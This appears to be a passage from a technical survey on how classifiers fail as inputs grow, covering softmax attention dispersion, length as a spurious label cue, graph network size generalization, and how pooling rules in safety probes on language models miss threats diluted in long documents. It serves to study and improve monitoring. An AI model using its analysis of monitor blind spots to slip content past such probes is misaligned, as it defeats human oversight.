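where θ is the temperature, a positive number that is normally 1. (It has nothing to do with the rotary angles.) The lemma assumes that all scores lie between two constants, m and M, however many items there are. The proof then takes three steps.

1. The numerator is at most exp(M/θ).
2. Each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ), so their sum is at least n × exp(m/θ).
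3. Dividing the two gives αₖ ≤ exp((M − m)/θ) / n.

Exchanging m and M gives a lower bound, αₖ ≥ exp(−(M − m)/θ) / n. Every weight therefore lies between two constants divided by n. As the number of items n grows without limit, every weight goes to zero, even if only one item is relevant.

For example, suppose one token is clear evidence of a threat and scores 6 points above every other token. At temperature 1, its weight in a sequence of n tokens is e⁶ / (e⁶ + n − 1), where e⁶ ≈ 403.

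| Number of tokens | Weight on the evidence | Weight on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 32,000 | 0.012 | 0.988 |

In all three rows, the evidence token has 403 times the weight of any other single token, but at 32,000 tokens the other tokens combined outweigh it. To keep its weight at 0.96, its lead in score would have to grow from 6 points to about 13.7.

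The loss depends on the evidence share. If the text of 32,000 tokens contained 32 such pieces of evidence instead of one, their combined weight would be 0.29, the same as for one piece among 1,000 tokens. In general, if a fraction p of the tokens leads the rest by g points, the combined weight of that fraction is

p × e^g / (p × e^g + 1 − p),

which doesn't contain n at all. Length therefore dilutes the evidence only when the evidence fails to grow with the text. The familiar share doesn't appear in the formula either, although unfamiliar filler could score higher than the filler in training and so reduce the lead.

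The assumption of bounded scores holds for most text models. A tokenizer has a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many starting vectors. Each layer applies continuous functions or takes weighted averages, and both keep a bounded set of vectors bounded. Veličković and colleagues use this argument to show that every head that attends to the whole input must spread out its attention once the input is long enough.

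### The length at which a model fails

The lemma's upper limit may not restrict attention weights until n is very large. In the example above, the limit for 16 tokens is 403/16, or about 25, which is no restriction because a weight can't exceed 1. The limit restricts the weights only when n is larger than exp((M − m)/θ), which varies enormously between heads.

Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores in two of Google's Gemma models as they processed about 4,000 tokens of program code. The average was 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. A head with a difference of 5.69 can give a single token at most about 7% of its weight at that length. But the largest difference in the 2B model was 14.78, which would let a head put up to 99.8% of its weight on one token among 4,000, or 72% among a million. A few such heads might be enough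 to find a single threat in a very long document.

The rest of the classifier also affects the length at which it fails. Suppose the head feeds a rule that reports a threat if the evidence has a weight above 0.5. With a lead of 6 points, this rule fails once there are more than 404 tokens. With a threshold of 0.05, it would work up to about 7,700 tokens. Training on short texts does little to favor the lower threshold, because the evidence has a high weight in all of them. The lemma guarantees failure only when the weight becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, but real classifiers can fail on much shorter texts.

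An attention probe is directly exposed to dispersion because it takes a softmax-weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt. Dispersion is probably one reason the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained without long prompts missed most long attacks.

### The maximum test and adaptive temperature

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network on sets of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The network had one attention head and no position code, which rules out unfamiliar positions as a cause of failure. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. All the items came from the same distribution, so only the set size changed, and the evidence share changed with it.

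The proposed repair, adaptive temperature, adjusts the temperature at test time without retraining. A lower temperature makes the largest weights larger. In the example with 32,000 tokens, lowering the temperature, θ, from 1 to 0.5 would raise the weight on the evidence from 0.012 to 0.84. The method first computes the ordinary weights and their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the entropy is above 0.5, a fitted formula converts it into a new temperature, which is never higher than 1. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs.

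| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax (%) | Adaptive temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 64 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

The network performed well at four times its largest training size, but at 16,384 items it was barely better than guessing. The repair raised accuracy by at most 3.9 points, at 1,024 items, where the accuracy loss was almost 45 points. The gains were statistically significant from 64 items up.

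Dispersion may explain only part of the decline, because the task also gets harder as the set grows. The highest of 16 random priorities exceeds the second highest by about 0.06 on average. With 16,384 priorities, the average gap shrinks to about 0.00006, so a small error in the scores can put the wrong item first. Lowering the temperature then increases the weight on the wrong item. This is why Veličković and colleagues don't set the temperature to zero, even though doing so would remove dispersion entirely. It may also be why their repair recovers so little.

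The formula doesn't transfer easily to language models either. It is meant to concentrate attention on one item, but a number or phrase in a text often spans several tokens. In tests with Gemma 2B on a set of algorithmic problems, applying the formula only at test time didn't work well. The formula helped on most of the problems once the model was also fine-tuned with it.

### Alternatives to softmax

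Some attention functions, such as the α-entmax family, give low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens can't add up. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax weights on bounded scores approach the most even spread possible as a text grows, while the spread of α-entmax weights depends only on the number of items with a weight above zero. This helps only if that number stays small, and spread-out attention is not the only obstacle at long lengths, according to the paper.

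Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, found no consistent benefit from entmax or a related function, sparsemax, but they studied a different failure. Their transformers, trained on sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested on up to 200, had to decide whether statements such as "every number in the sequence is positive" were true. Small models trained from scratch did well on the longer sequences when the numbers came from the same distribution as in training. When a sequence contained one very large number, such as 70, almost all the attention went to that number and the models ignored the rest.

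The lemma doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when scores are bounded. A vocabulary of word fragments keeps scores bounded, but these models received raw numbers of any size. Softmax can therefore spread attention too thinly when there are many ordinary items and concentrate it too much when one item is extreme. Sharpening the weights addresses only the first problem.

The good results on longer sequences need some caution, because "false" is almost always the right answer for long ones. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, ten numbers are all positive only about once in 1,000 sequences. Even so, Naim and colleagues report that two larger language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, failed to generalize to longer sequences when given five worked examples, and that fine-tuning the 8B model didn't fix this.

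A model can also leave its attention weights unnormalized, so that they don't have to add up to 1. The lemma then doesn't apply, but Veličković and colleagues warn that ranking items becomes harder. When Singh and colleagues removed the normalization from their attention head, it still solved the task at the training lengths but failed on longer sequences.

### Overfitting to the training length

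A model can also learn habits that work only at the training lengths. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained transformers on translation and simple text editing. Performance dropped sharply when the lengths differed from those in training, and the models tended to produce outputs of the lengths they had seen in training, whatever the length of the input. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, a later study of editing tasks, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) found that models often coped with shorter sequences but had serious problems with longer ones.

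Those models write a sequence, and some of their errors come from stopping at the wrong point. A classifier can't make that error because it gives a single answer, but it can still overfit to length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers on problems in modular arithmetic (as on a clock, where 7 + 8 gives 3) and tested them on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models that learned only from final answers scored between 0.00 and 0.04. This held whether the longest training sequences had 5 items or 30.

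More training can make this worse. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that language models performed best on longer texts after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then deteriorated. Turning off weight decay delayed the peak to 44,000 steps, but performance later fell to almost half that level. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the decline considerably. The tests measured text prediction and retrieval, so the numbers may not apply to classifiers. But the results suggest that choosing when to stop training by accuracy on short texts could select a model that is worse on long ones.

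When training and test lengths match, the length can matter very little. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) trained and tested classifiers of policy texts on inputs cut at 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and found no significant difference in performance. The first 512 tokens were often enough to identify the topic.

### Length as a cue for the label

If one class has longer texts than the other in the training data, a classifier can get many answers right from length alone. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022, *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*) encountered this problem with insurance claims, where the files on catastrophic claims and ordinary ones have different lengths. They reproduced the problem with public data by choosing which examples to keep.

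In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They trained it only on short positive reviews and long negative ones, with the cutoff between short and long at about 125 tokens. They then tested it on reviews that followed the same rule and on the remaining short negative and long positive ones. In further versions, they let the two length ranges overlap. The table gives accuracy in percent.

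| Overlap of the two classes in length | All test reviews | Same pattern as in training | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| 80% | 94 | 99 | 89 |
| 50% | 75 | 99 | 43 |
| 25% | 64 | 100 | 19 |
| 0% | 56 | 100 | 0 |

With no overlap in length between the two classes, RoBERTa classified every review correctly when its length was typical of the correct class and every review incorrectly when its length was typical of the other class. With 50% overlap, it still did worse than chance on reviews whose length was typical of the wrong class. These are single runs, but the result was almost identical with three other models and also appeared in a second set of reviews. In the original data, where the lengths overlap by 88%, the effect almost disappeared.

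A test set taken from the same source as the training data would hide the problem. In the version with 50% overlap, accuracy on such a test set was 99%, higher than with the original data. Checking the lengths in use could also miss it, because the reversed reviews contain both short and long texts, like the training set, but the classes they belong to have changed. A simple precaution is to train a second classifier on length alone. If it does much better than chance, length is available as a shortcut.

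The position embeddings don't seem to cause the problem. Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained different parts of RoBERTa separately. When they trained only the embeddings, accuracy was 54% with the training pattern and 55% with the reversed pattern, so the model had learned nothing. When they trained only the attention layers, accuracy was 100% and 0%. Training only the final classification layer gave 98% and 51%, so RoBERTa's features already contained information about length. Earlier research cited in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also found that models' sentence vectors preserve information about sentence length.

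Language models can also pick up text length as a cue from a few examples in a prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave five models (2.7 to 8 billion parameters) 16 labelled examples, eight from among the longest texts of one class and eight from among the shortest of the other. The models became less accurate on texts whose length didn't match the examples of their class. The effect generally began at about eight examples and grew with more examples. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to cause it. Larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible.

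Outside such controlled experiments, it is harder to prove that length caused a failure. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a classifier on Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. On a second collection, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although only half were. A classifier that relied on length would do this, but the two collections also differ in their sources and topics. Cutting all the articles in the first collection to 50 words lowered the F1 score by only 0.007, so the classifier could do nearly as well with most of the length difference removed. Haroon also reports an F1 score of 0.005 on the second collection, which can't be right if the accuracy of 50.1% in the same table is correct. Labelling nearly everything fake in a balanced collection gives an average F1 of about 0.33.

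The length of an AI-written answer can also help detect false statements in it. *HalluCXR* (2026) studied AI-written descriptions of chest X-rays and found that a model using only the length of an answer predicted whether it contained a false statement with an AUC of 0.843. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer with a false statement scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Adding the AI's confidence and other features raised the AUC only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that answer length often detected false statements as well as more sophisticated methods did, or better.

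A detector that uses answer length to predict false statements works only as long as longer answers are more likely to contain them. In *HalluCXR*, 97.3% of the longest fifth of the answers contained false statements, compared with 34.6% of the second-shortest fifth. But the figure for the shortest fifth was 59.1%, partly because one system gave short answers that were often wrong. For narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length was no better than guessing (AUC 0.449).

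## Graphs: size changes local structure

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people and their friendships or atoms and their chemical bonds. Adding people to a social network can give its existing members new friends, whereas adding a sentence to a text leaves the earlier sentences unchanged. A large graph can therefore differ from a small one in the connections around every node.

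Graph neural networks (GNNs) classify whole graphs or individual nodes. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describe it, called its features. In each layer, every node v gets new features by the same rule:

new features of v = σ(W₂ × features of v + W₁ × sum of its neighbours' features + b).

The network learns W₁, W₂ and b during training, while σ is a fixed nonlinear function. After d layers, a node's features depend only on nodes at most d edges away. To classify a whole graph, the network then pools the node features, for example by summing them. None of these steps requires a fixed number of nodes, so a GNN accepts graphs of any size.

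### Neighbourhoods missing from the training data

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) uses d-patterns to describe what a GNN can learn about a node. A node's 0-pattern is its starting features. The 1-pattern adds how many neighbours have each set of starting features, the 2-pattern adds the neighbours' 1-patterns, and so on. If all nodes start with the same features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree (the number of neighbours), and its 2-pattern also includes its neighbours' degrees.

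A GNN with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some GNN with d + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs. A GNN can therefore be right on every pattern in the training data and still be wrong on others.

Counting edges is a simple example. Adding up the degrees of all nodes counts each edge twice, so each node should contribute half its degree. Suppose the training graphs are stars, with one, two or three outer nodes attached to a central node. No node has a degree above 3, and all the rules in this table give the right count on every training graph.

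| Contribution of each node | Edges counted, 3 outer nodes | Edges counted, 10 outer nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Half its degree | 3 | 10 |
| Half its degree, but never more than 1.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Half its degree, plus 100 for each neighbour beyond the third | 3 | 710 |

In the larger star, 10 of the 11 nodes (91%) have degree 1, which is common in the training data. But the center node, whose degree of 10 is unfamiliar, can by itself make the answer wrong by any amount.

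Yehudai and colleagues prove a general version, which assumes that every large graph contains a node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. Then, for any graph-level regression task that a d-layer GNN can solve, some GNN with at most d + 3 layers has no error on the small graphs and arbitrarily large error on all the large ones.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a bad solution. For edge counting, however, a one-layer GNN trained on graphs that are too similar provably ends up with one, with probability 1 over its random starting weights. For example, if every training graph had 10 nodes and 20 edges, "twice the number of nodes" would give the right answer on all of them. Weight decay and similar penalties don't generally lead to the correct rule.

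### Graph families that escape the problem

Yehudai and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces a solution that works on graphs of every size. They generated random graphs by connecting each pair of nodes with probability p, and labeled them using a GNN with fixed random weights, which guaranteed that such a solution existed. They then trained a second GNN on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with p = 0.3. Its error was almost zero on new graphs of the same sizes but increased as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes.

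With p fixed at 0.3, the average degree rises from about 13 in a 45-node graph to about 45 in a 150-node graph. Degrees above 25 are rare in the training graphs, and degrees below 30 are rare in the largest test graphs, so hardly any node in those test graphs has a neighbourhood like those in the training graphs.

Lowering p to keep the average degree constant made the GNN perform much better on large graphs. On graphs of 100 nodes, its error was lowest at p = 0.15, the value that keeps the average degree constant when the graph doubles in size. Most of the failure therefore came from the unfamiliar neighbourhoods rather than the number of nodes.

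Graph families avoid this problem if their typical neighbourhoods don't depend on size. Examples are square grids, where every inner node has four neighbours, and random graphs with a constant average degree. Molecules come close, because chemistry limits how many bonds an atom can form. Social networks often do have the problem. In preferential attachment, a standard model of them, new nodes connect mostly to nodes that already have many connections, so the highest degree rises as the network grows. Graphs that link nearby points in a 3D scan have a similar problem, because a denser scan gives each point more neighbours.

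However, graphs with familiar d-patterns can still differ from the training graphs. In a ring of six nodes, every node has two neighbours, each of which also has two. The same is true of two separate triangles, so a GNN of this kind can't distinguish the two graphs if all nodes start with the same features.

Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, found that the small graphs in their molecule and protein datasets lacked the long cycles found in larger graphs, a difference that d-patterns captured poorly. They compared graphs by their spectra, sets of numbers computed from each graph's connections. In the BBBP molecule dataset, spectra differed 3.1 times as much between graphs of different sizes as between graphs of similar size. Lengthening the cycles in the small graphs reduced this ratio to 2.7, so cycle length explains only part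 of the difference. Giving GNNs information about cycles raised F1 scores by up to 8% on test graphs 2 to 10 times larger than the training graphs.

### Results on real graphs

Yehudai and colleagues also tested a three-layer GNN on seven real datasets, each with two classes. They trained it on the smallest half of the graphs and tested it on the largest tenth.

Their repair adds a training stage that uses large graphs without labels. For each node, the GNN learns to predict how many nodes of each kind lie one step away, two steps away and so on. It then learns the actual task from the labelled small graphs. In the table, a pattern distance of 0 means small and large graphs have the same mix of d-patterns, and 1 means they have none in common. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

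| Dataset | Pattern distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large graphs, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| Twitch (social) | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| IMDB (social) | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 84.7 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| DD (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 |
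| Average | | 70.0 | 63.5 | 67.5 |

The social networks fit the theory, since their small and large graphs share almost no patterns and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. The biological datasets fit less well. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points on NCI1 and NCI109 but rose on DD, although the pattern distance is about the same for all three. Differences in cycle length may partly explain this.

The repair raised average accuracy by 4 points, but the largest gain was on Proteins, where the untreated GNN had lost no accuracy on large graphs. So some of the benefit probably has little to do with size. The repaired GNN's accuracy also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 12 points. In separate tests, the repair failed to solve edge counting.

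Often no large graphs are available before deployment. In *SizeShiftReg*, Buffelli, Liò and Vandin (2022) simulate the size shift using only the training graphs. They merge groups of neighbouring nodes to make versions of each graph with 80% and 90% as many nodes. During training, they penalise the GNN for producing different distributions of node features for a graph and its reduced versions. Each pass through the training data takes about 50% longer, but the trained model needs no extra computation.

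They used the same kind of split, with test graphs 3 to 9 times larger than the training graphs on average. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient because the classes were unbalanced. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Across three types of GNN and four biological datasets, the average coefficient rose from about 0.21 to 0.26. The reported relative gains of 21% to 30% are correct, but the classifiers remained poor.

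Simulating larger size shifts didn't help. With one type of GNN, reducing graphs to 10% of their nodes gave a score of 0.07 on NCI1, compared with 0.22 for reductions to 80% and 90% and 0.19 without the penalty. Merging so many nodes probably removes the structure that determines the label.

Buffelli and colleagues also tested Deezer graphs, where their GNNs scored between 0.49 and 0.59 even without the penalty. These scores are hard to reconcile with the below-chance accuracy of 41.1% that Yehudai and colleagues report for Deezer. The performance loss from a size shift seems to depend heavily on the network and its training.

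### Finding communities and counting triangles

In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) generated graphs with known communities, which are groups of nodes with characteristic features and connections. They trained nine types of model on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes. The two tasks were identifying each node's community and counting the triangles in the whole graph.

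Performance at identifying communities fell by only about 2% when graph size changed. Most of the evidence for a node's community is in its own features and those of its neighbours, and neighbourhoods stayed similar because the generator sets the average degree separately from the number of nodes. For an average degree of 10, it connects about 10% of all pairs in a 100-node graph but only 1.4% in a 700-node graph. The test is therefore mild, and the result may not hold for networks whose degrees grow with size. When the researchers changed the average degree instead, GIN, a standard GNN, was highly sensitive to the change in graphs with low degrees.

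Only GPS, Neural Sheaf Diffusion and GIN learned to count triangles at the training sizes. GIN failed on larger graphs. The other two still worked, although Neural Sheaf Diffusion ran out of memory on the largest. Van Langendonck and colleagues conclude that traditional GNNs overfit to the training sizes.

A likely reason is that GIN can't detect triangles directly, as the ring of six nodes shows, so it has to estimate their number from other clues, such as degrees. These clues can change with graph size differently than the number of triangles does. A random graph with n nodes and average degree d has about n³/6 groups of three nodes, and each group forms a triangle with probability of about (d/n)³, so the expected number of triangles is about d³/6, regardless of n. If every node added a similar amount to the estimate, the estimate would grow with the graph while the true number hardly changed.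 A GNN could learn a correction that works between 50 and 200 nodes but not at 700. The GraphUniverse graphs have communities and uneven degrees, so their triangle counts won't follow this formula exactly.

Levin and colleagues trained models to estimate a weighted density of triangles. An ordinary GNN's outputs provably transfer across graph sizes, which makes them consistent but not necessarily correct. The GNN did poorly on large graphs because it can't represent the task well enough.

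### Conditions for transfer between sizes

The proofs by Levin and colleagues cover random graphs with a fixed edge probability p, the same family on which Yehudai and colleagues saw GNNs fail. The results are compatible because the networks scale their sums differently. Yehudai and colleagues' GNN adds up the neighbours' features, so the total grows with the degree. If each layer also divides that total by the number of nodes, the degree matters only as a fraction of the graph's size, and 13 neighbours out of 45 nodes and 45 out of 150 both give a ratio of about 0.3.

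Dividing a node's neighbour count by the number of nodes would cause a mismatch between small and large graphs if their average degree is the same. A node with 13 neighbours would get 0.29 in a 45-node graph and 0.09 in a 150-node graph. The right scaling therefore depends on how the graphs grow, and also on whether the label depends on totals or proportions.

Levin and colleagues require continuity as well as matching outputs for equivalent graphs. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) explains that with matching outputs alone, a prediction transfers only to exact equivalents of a training input, while real inputs are only close to one. For example, a random graph in which each pair of nodes is connected with probability 0.5 resembles a graph in which every pair has a connection of strength 0.5. Levin and colleagues tested an untrained network that met only the matching condition. It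 gave the same output for the second kind of graph at every size, but its outputs for random graphs didn't approach that value.

Transfer may still be possible without continuity. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the outputs of certain more expressive networks converge as random graphs grow, although not to the output for the idealized limit. Two large random graphs would then still get similar outputs.

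Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, study node classifiers that learn from one large graph and then classify the nodes of new ones. They bound how much worse such a classifier is than the best possible one:

excess error ≤ 2 × transferability error + 2 × estimation error + approximation error.

The transferability error is the largest gap, among all the classifiers that training could choose, between a classifier's expected error at the training size and the limit of that error as graphs grow. The estimation error comes from having only one training graph, and the approximation error comes from what the chosen type of model cannot represent. The bound applies only if each classifier's expected error approaches a limit, though that limit may be high.

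A GNN can also fail on larger graphs because the information it needs is too many steps away. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, consider a ring in which each node holds an independent random number. Suppose the target for each node is the sum of all numbers within √N steps, where N is the number of nodes, scaled to have a variance of 1. With 9 nodes, the sum covers 7 numbers, and a three-layer GNN can reach all of them. With 100 nodes, it covers 21 numbers, but the GNN still reaches only 7. Its mean squared error is then at least 1 − 7/21 = 0.67, compared with 1 for always guessing zero. Every neighbourhood within three steps looks the same as in training, and retraining the three-layer GNN on large graphs wouldn't lower this minimum.

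As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose applying the same trained layer more times on larger graphs. This works only if the layer remains accurate when repeated, because small errors can accumulate. They also propose freezing the layer and using a few labelled graphs of intermediate size to train a small controller that adjusts the layer's output between repetitions.

For some tasks, training can provably find a rule that works at every size. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Nerem and others on finding shortest paths. Under certain conditions, training with a penalty that favors sparse weights produces a GNN that carries out Bellman-Ford, a standard algorithm for the problem that works on graphs of any size.

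## How pooling rules respond to the evidence share

A classifier that accepts inputs of any size has to combine, or pool, many partial results into one answer. ResNet-50 averages over positions in an image, graph networks often sum over nodes, and most probes on language models combine one score per token. If only a small part of a long input bears on its label, the pooling rule can determine whether the classifier finds that part. Several rules are still in use. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes that read only the last token, probes that average over all tokens and probes that learn a weight for each token.

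A simplified case is enough to compare the rules. Suppose a probe scores every token in a threatening passage a = 2 and every harmless token b = −1, and reports a threat if the pooled score exceeds the threshold τ = 0. The passage has 200 tokens, and the rest of the document is harmless.

### When one positive part decides the label

Research on multiple-instance learning, where only whole bags have labels, uses the word "instances" for a bag's parts. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) writes this as

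Y = max(y₁, …, y_K),

where Y is the bag's label and each y is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one. Documents that count as harmful if any passage is harmful follow this rule. So do microscope slides that count as cancerous if any part of the tissue contains a tumour. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) applies the same rule to sequences such as audio recordings, with each short frame as an instance.

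If a classifier could label every instance perfectly, the maximum of those labels would be the right label for a bag of any size. Real classifiers mislabel some instances, and the pooling rule determines how those mistakes affect the bag's label. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues, 2020) describes the two typical failures when the evidence share is low. Mean pooling misses positive bags because the many negative instances outweigh the few positive ones, while max pooling raises a false alarm if even one negative instance gets a high score.

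The mean is the natural pooling rule for labels such as "mostly positive review". The maximum is wrong for these labels because it can let one positive sentence decide the result.

### The mean fails below a fixed evidence share

If a fraction s of the tokens is evidence, the mean score is

s·a + (1 − s)·b = b + s·(a − b).

This is above the threshold only if

s > s* = (τ − b) / (a − b).

With the numbers above, s* = (0 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3. In a document of 400 tokens, the 200-token passage has an evidence share of 50%, the mean score is 0.5 and the probe finds the threat. In a document of 4,000 tokens, the share is 5%, the score is −0.85 and the probe misses it. The limit for this passage is a document of 600 tokens, where its share is 1/3.

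The formula doesn't include the number of tokens. Copying the 400-token document ten times also gives 4,000 tokens, but the evidence share stays at 50%, so the score stays at 0.5. Input size therefore doesn't affect the mean as long as the evidence grows in proportion to the input.

Stronger evidence helps little. To bring the mean above zero in a document of 900,000 tokens, each token in the passage would have to score about 4,500 instead of 2. Lowering the threshold helps more. At τ = −0.9, s* drops to 3.3% and the probe can detect the passage in documents of up to 6,000 tokens. How low the threshold can go depends on how much the average scores of harmless documents vary.

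The familiar share affects the result by changing b. If the surrounding text is source code that the probe never saw in training, it might score −3 instead of −1. Then s* rises to 60%, and the probe misses the passage in any input longer than 333 tokens. If the code scores 0.5, the probe flags every long file, whether or not it contains a threat.

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) rejects averaging instance scores but allows that averaging the instances' features before scoring could work. For a linear probe, both methods give the same score. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that averaging a ChatGPT model's activations over all tokens performed substantially worse than using the last token alone.

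A probe on the last token has no pooling step of its own, so it relies on the language model's attention to bring the evidence to that token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, encourage this by adding a question to the end of the prompt about whether it contains harmful biological information. The language model needs more compute to process the extra text.

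### Attention moves the limit

Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one, where the weights come from applying softmax to a learned rating of each token. If the evidence receives a total weight of ω, the pooled score is ω·a + (1 − ω)·b, so the probe detects the passage if ω is above the same limit of 1/3.

Suppose the evidence tokens lead by g = 6 points, as in the earlier softmax example, so that each counts about 403 times as much as a harmless token. The condition ω > s* then becomes

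e^g × s / (1 − s) > s* / (1 − s*).

The right-hand side is 1/2, so the evidence share must be above about 0.12%. With attention, the probe can detect the 200-token passage in documents of up to about 160,000 tokens, compared with 600 tokens for the plain mean.

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* requires the weights to sum to 1 so that the size of the bag doesn't affect the result. This keeps the pooled features on the same scale, but it also disperses attention on long inputs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) raises the separate problem that nothing forces the learned weights to follow the rule that one positive instance makes the bag positive.

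### The maximum keeps the evidence and collects false alarms

With the maximum, the threatening passage scores 2 in a document of any length. But a longer harmless document contains more tokens that might get a high score by mistake. Suppose each harmless token has a probability p of scoring above the threshold. The probability that a given token causes no false alarm is 1 − p. If the tokens' errors are independent, the probability that none of n tokens does so is (1 − p)^n, and the false positive rate is

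1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.00001, or one token in 100,000, this is 1% for documents of 1,000 tokens and 63% for documents of 100,000. The table compares the rules' scores on documents that contain the 200-token passage. The last column is for harmless documents of the same length.

| Length in tokens | Evidence share | Score with the mean | Score with attention | False positive rate with the maximum |
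|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.99 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% | −0.40 | 1.97 | 1% |
| 4,000 | 5% | −0.85 | 1.87 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | −0.99 | 0.34 | 63% |
| 900,000 | 0.02% | −1.00 | −0.75 | 99.99% |

Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together. If a probe misclassifies one word of a sentence about network security, it will probably misclassify the next one too. Clustered errors affect fewer documents, so the formula, which assumes independent errors, usually overestimates the false positive rate. Without that assumption, the rate still can't exceed n × p, but this bound is only useful for short documents. It is 1% for 1,000 tokens and 100% for 100,000.

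The noisy-or rule is similar to the maximum but smoother. It treats each instance score as a probability and calculates the chance that at least one instance is positive, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K). All instances contribute to training, whereas the maximum uses only the highest-scoring one. But many low scores can combine into a false alarm. A thousand harmless instances with a probability of 0.001 each produce a combined score of 0.63.

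Raising the threshold can offset the growth in false alarms, and a small increase may be enough. If the scores of harmless tokens followed a normal distribution, keeping the false positive rate at 1% while going from 1,000 to 900,000 tokens would require raising the threshold by only about 1.3 standard deviations. The evidence would still score 2, so the probe would still detect it if the new threshold were below 2. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would require a larger increase.

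### Averages over short windows

A rolling-window mean combines mean and maximum pooling. It averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average as the pooled score. A window of one token would give the maximum, and a window as long as the document would give the mean.

Dilution now depends on the length of the window instead of the document. In the example, a ten-token window that contains k evidence tokens has an average of (3k − 10)/10, which is above zero if k is at least 4. The probe can therefore detect a four-token passage even in a document of 900,000 tokens. With a window of 1,000 tokens, the 200-token passage would fill only a fifth of the window, and the probe would miss it.

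Isolated errors do much less damage when scores are averaged over a ten-token window than when the maximum is used. If nine tokens score −1, the tenth has to score above 9 to raise the average above zero, whereas with the maximum it only has to score above 0. Suppose one harmless token in 1,000 scores 2 by mistake and the rest score −1. If these errors are independent, the maximum gives a false alarm on 63% of documents with 1,000 tokens. A window's average rises above zero only if at least four of its ten tokens are errors, which has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Even in a document with 900,000 windows, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.02%.

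The independence assumption matters even more here, because a whole harmless sentence can resemble a threat, and averaging ten of its tokens doesn't help.

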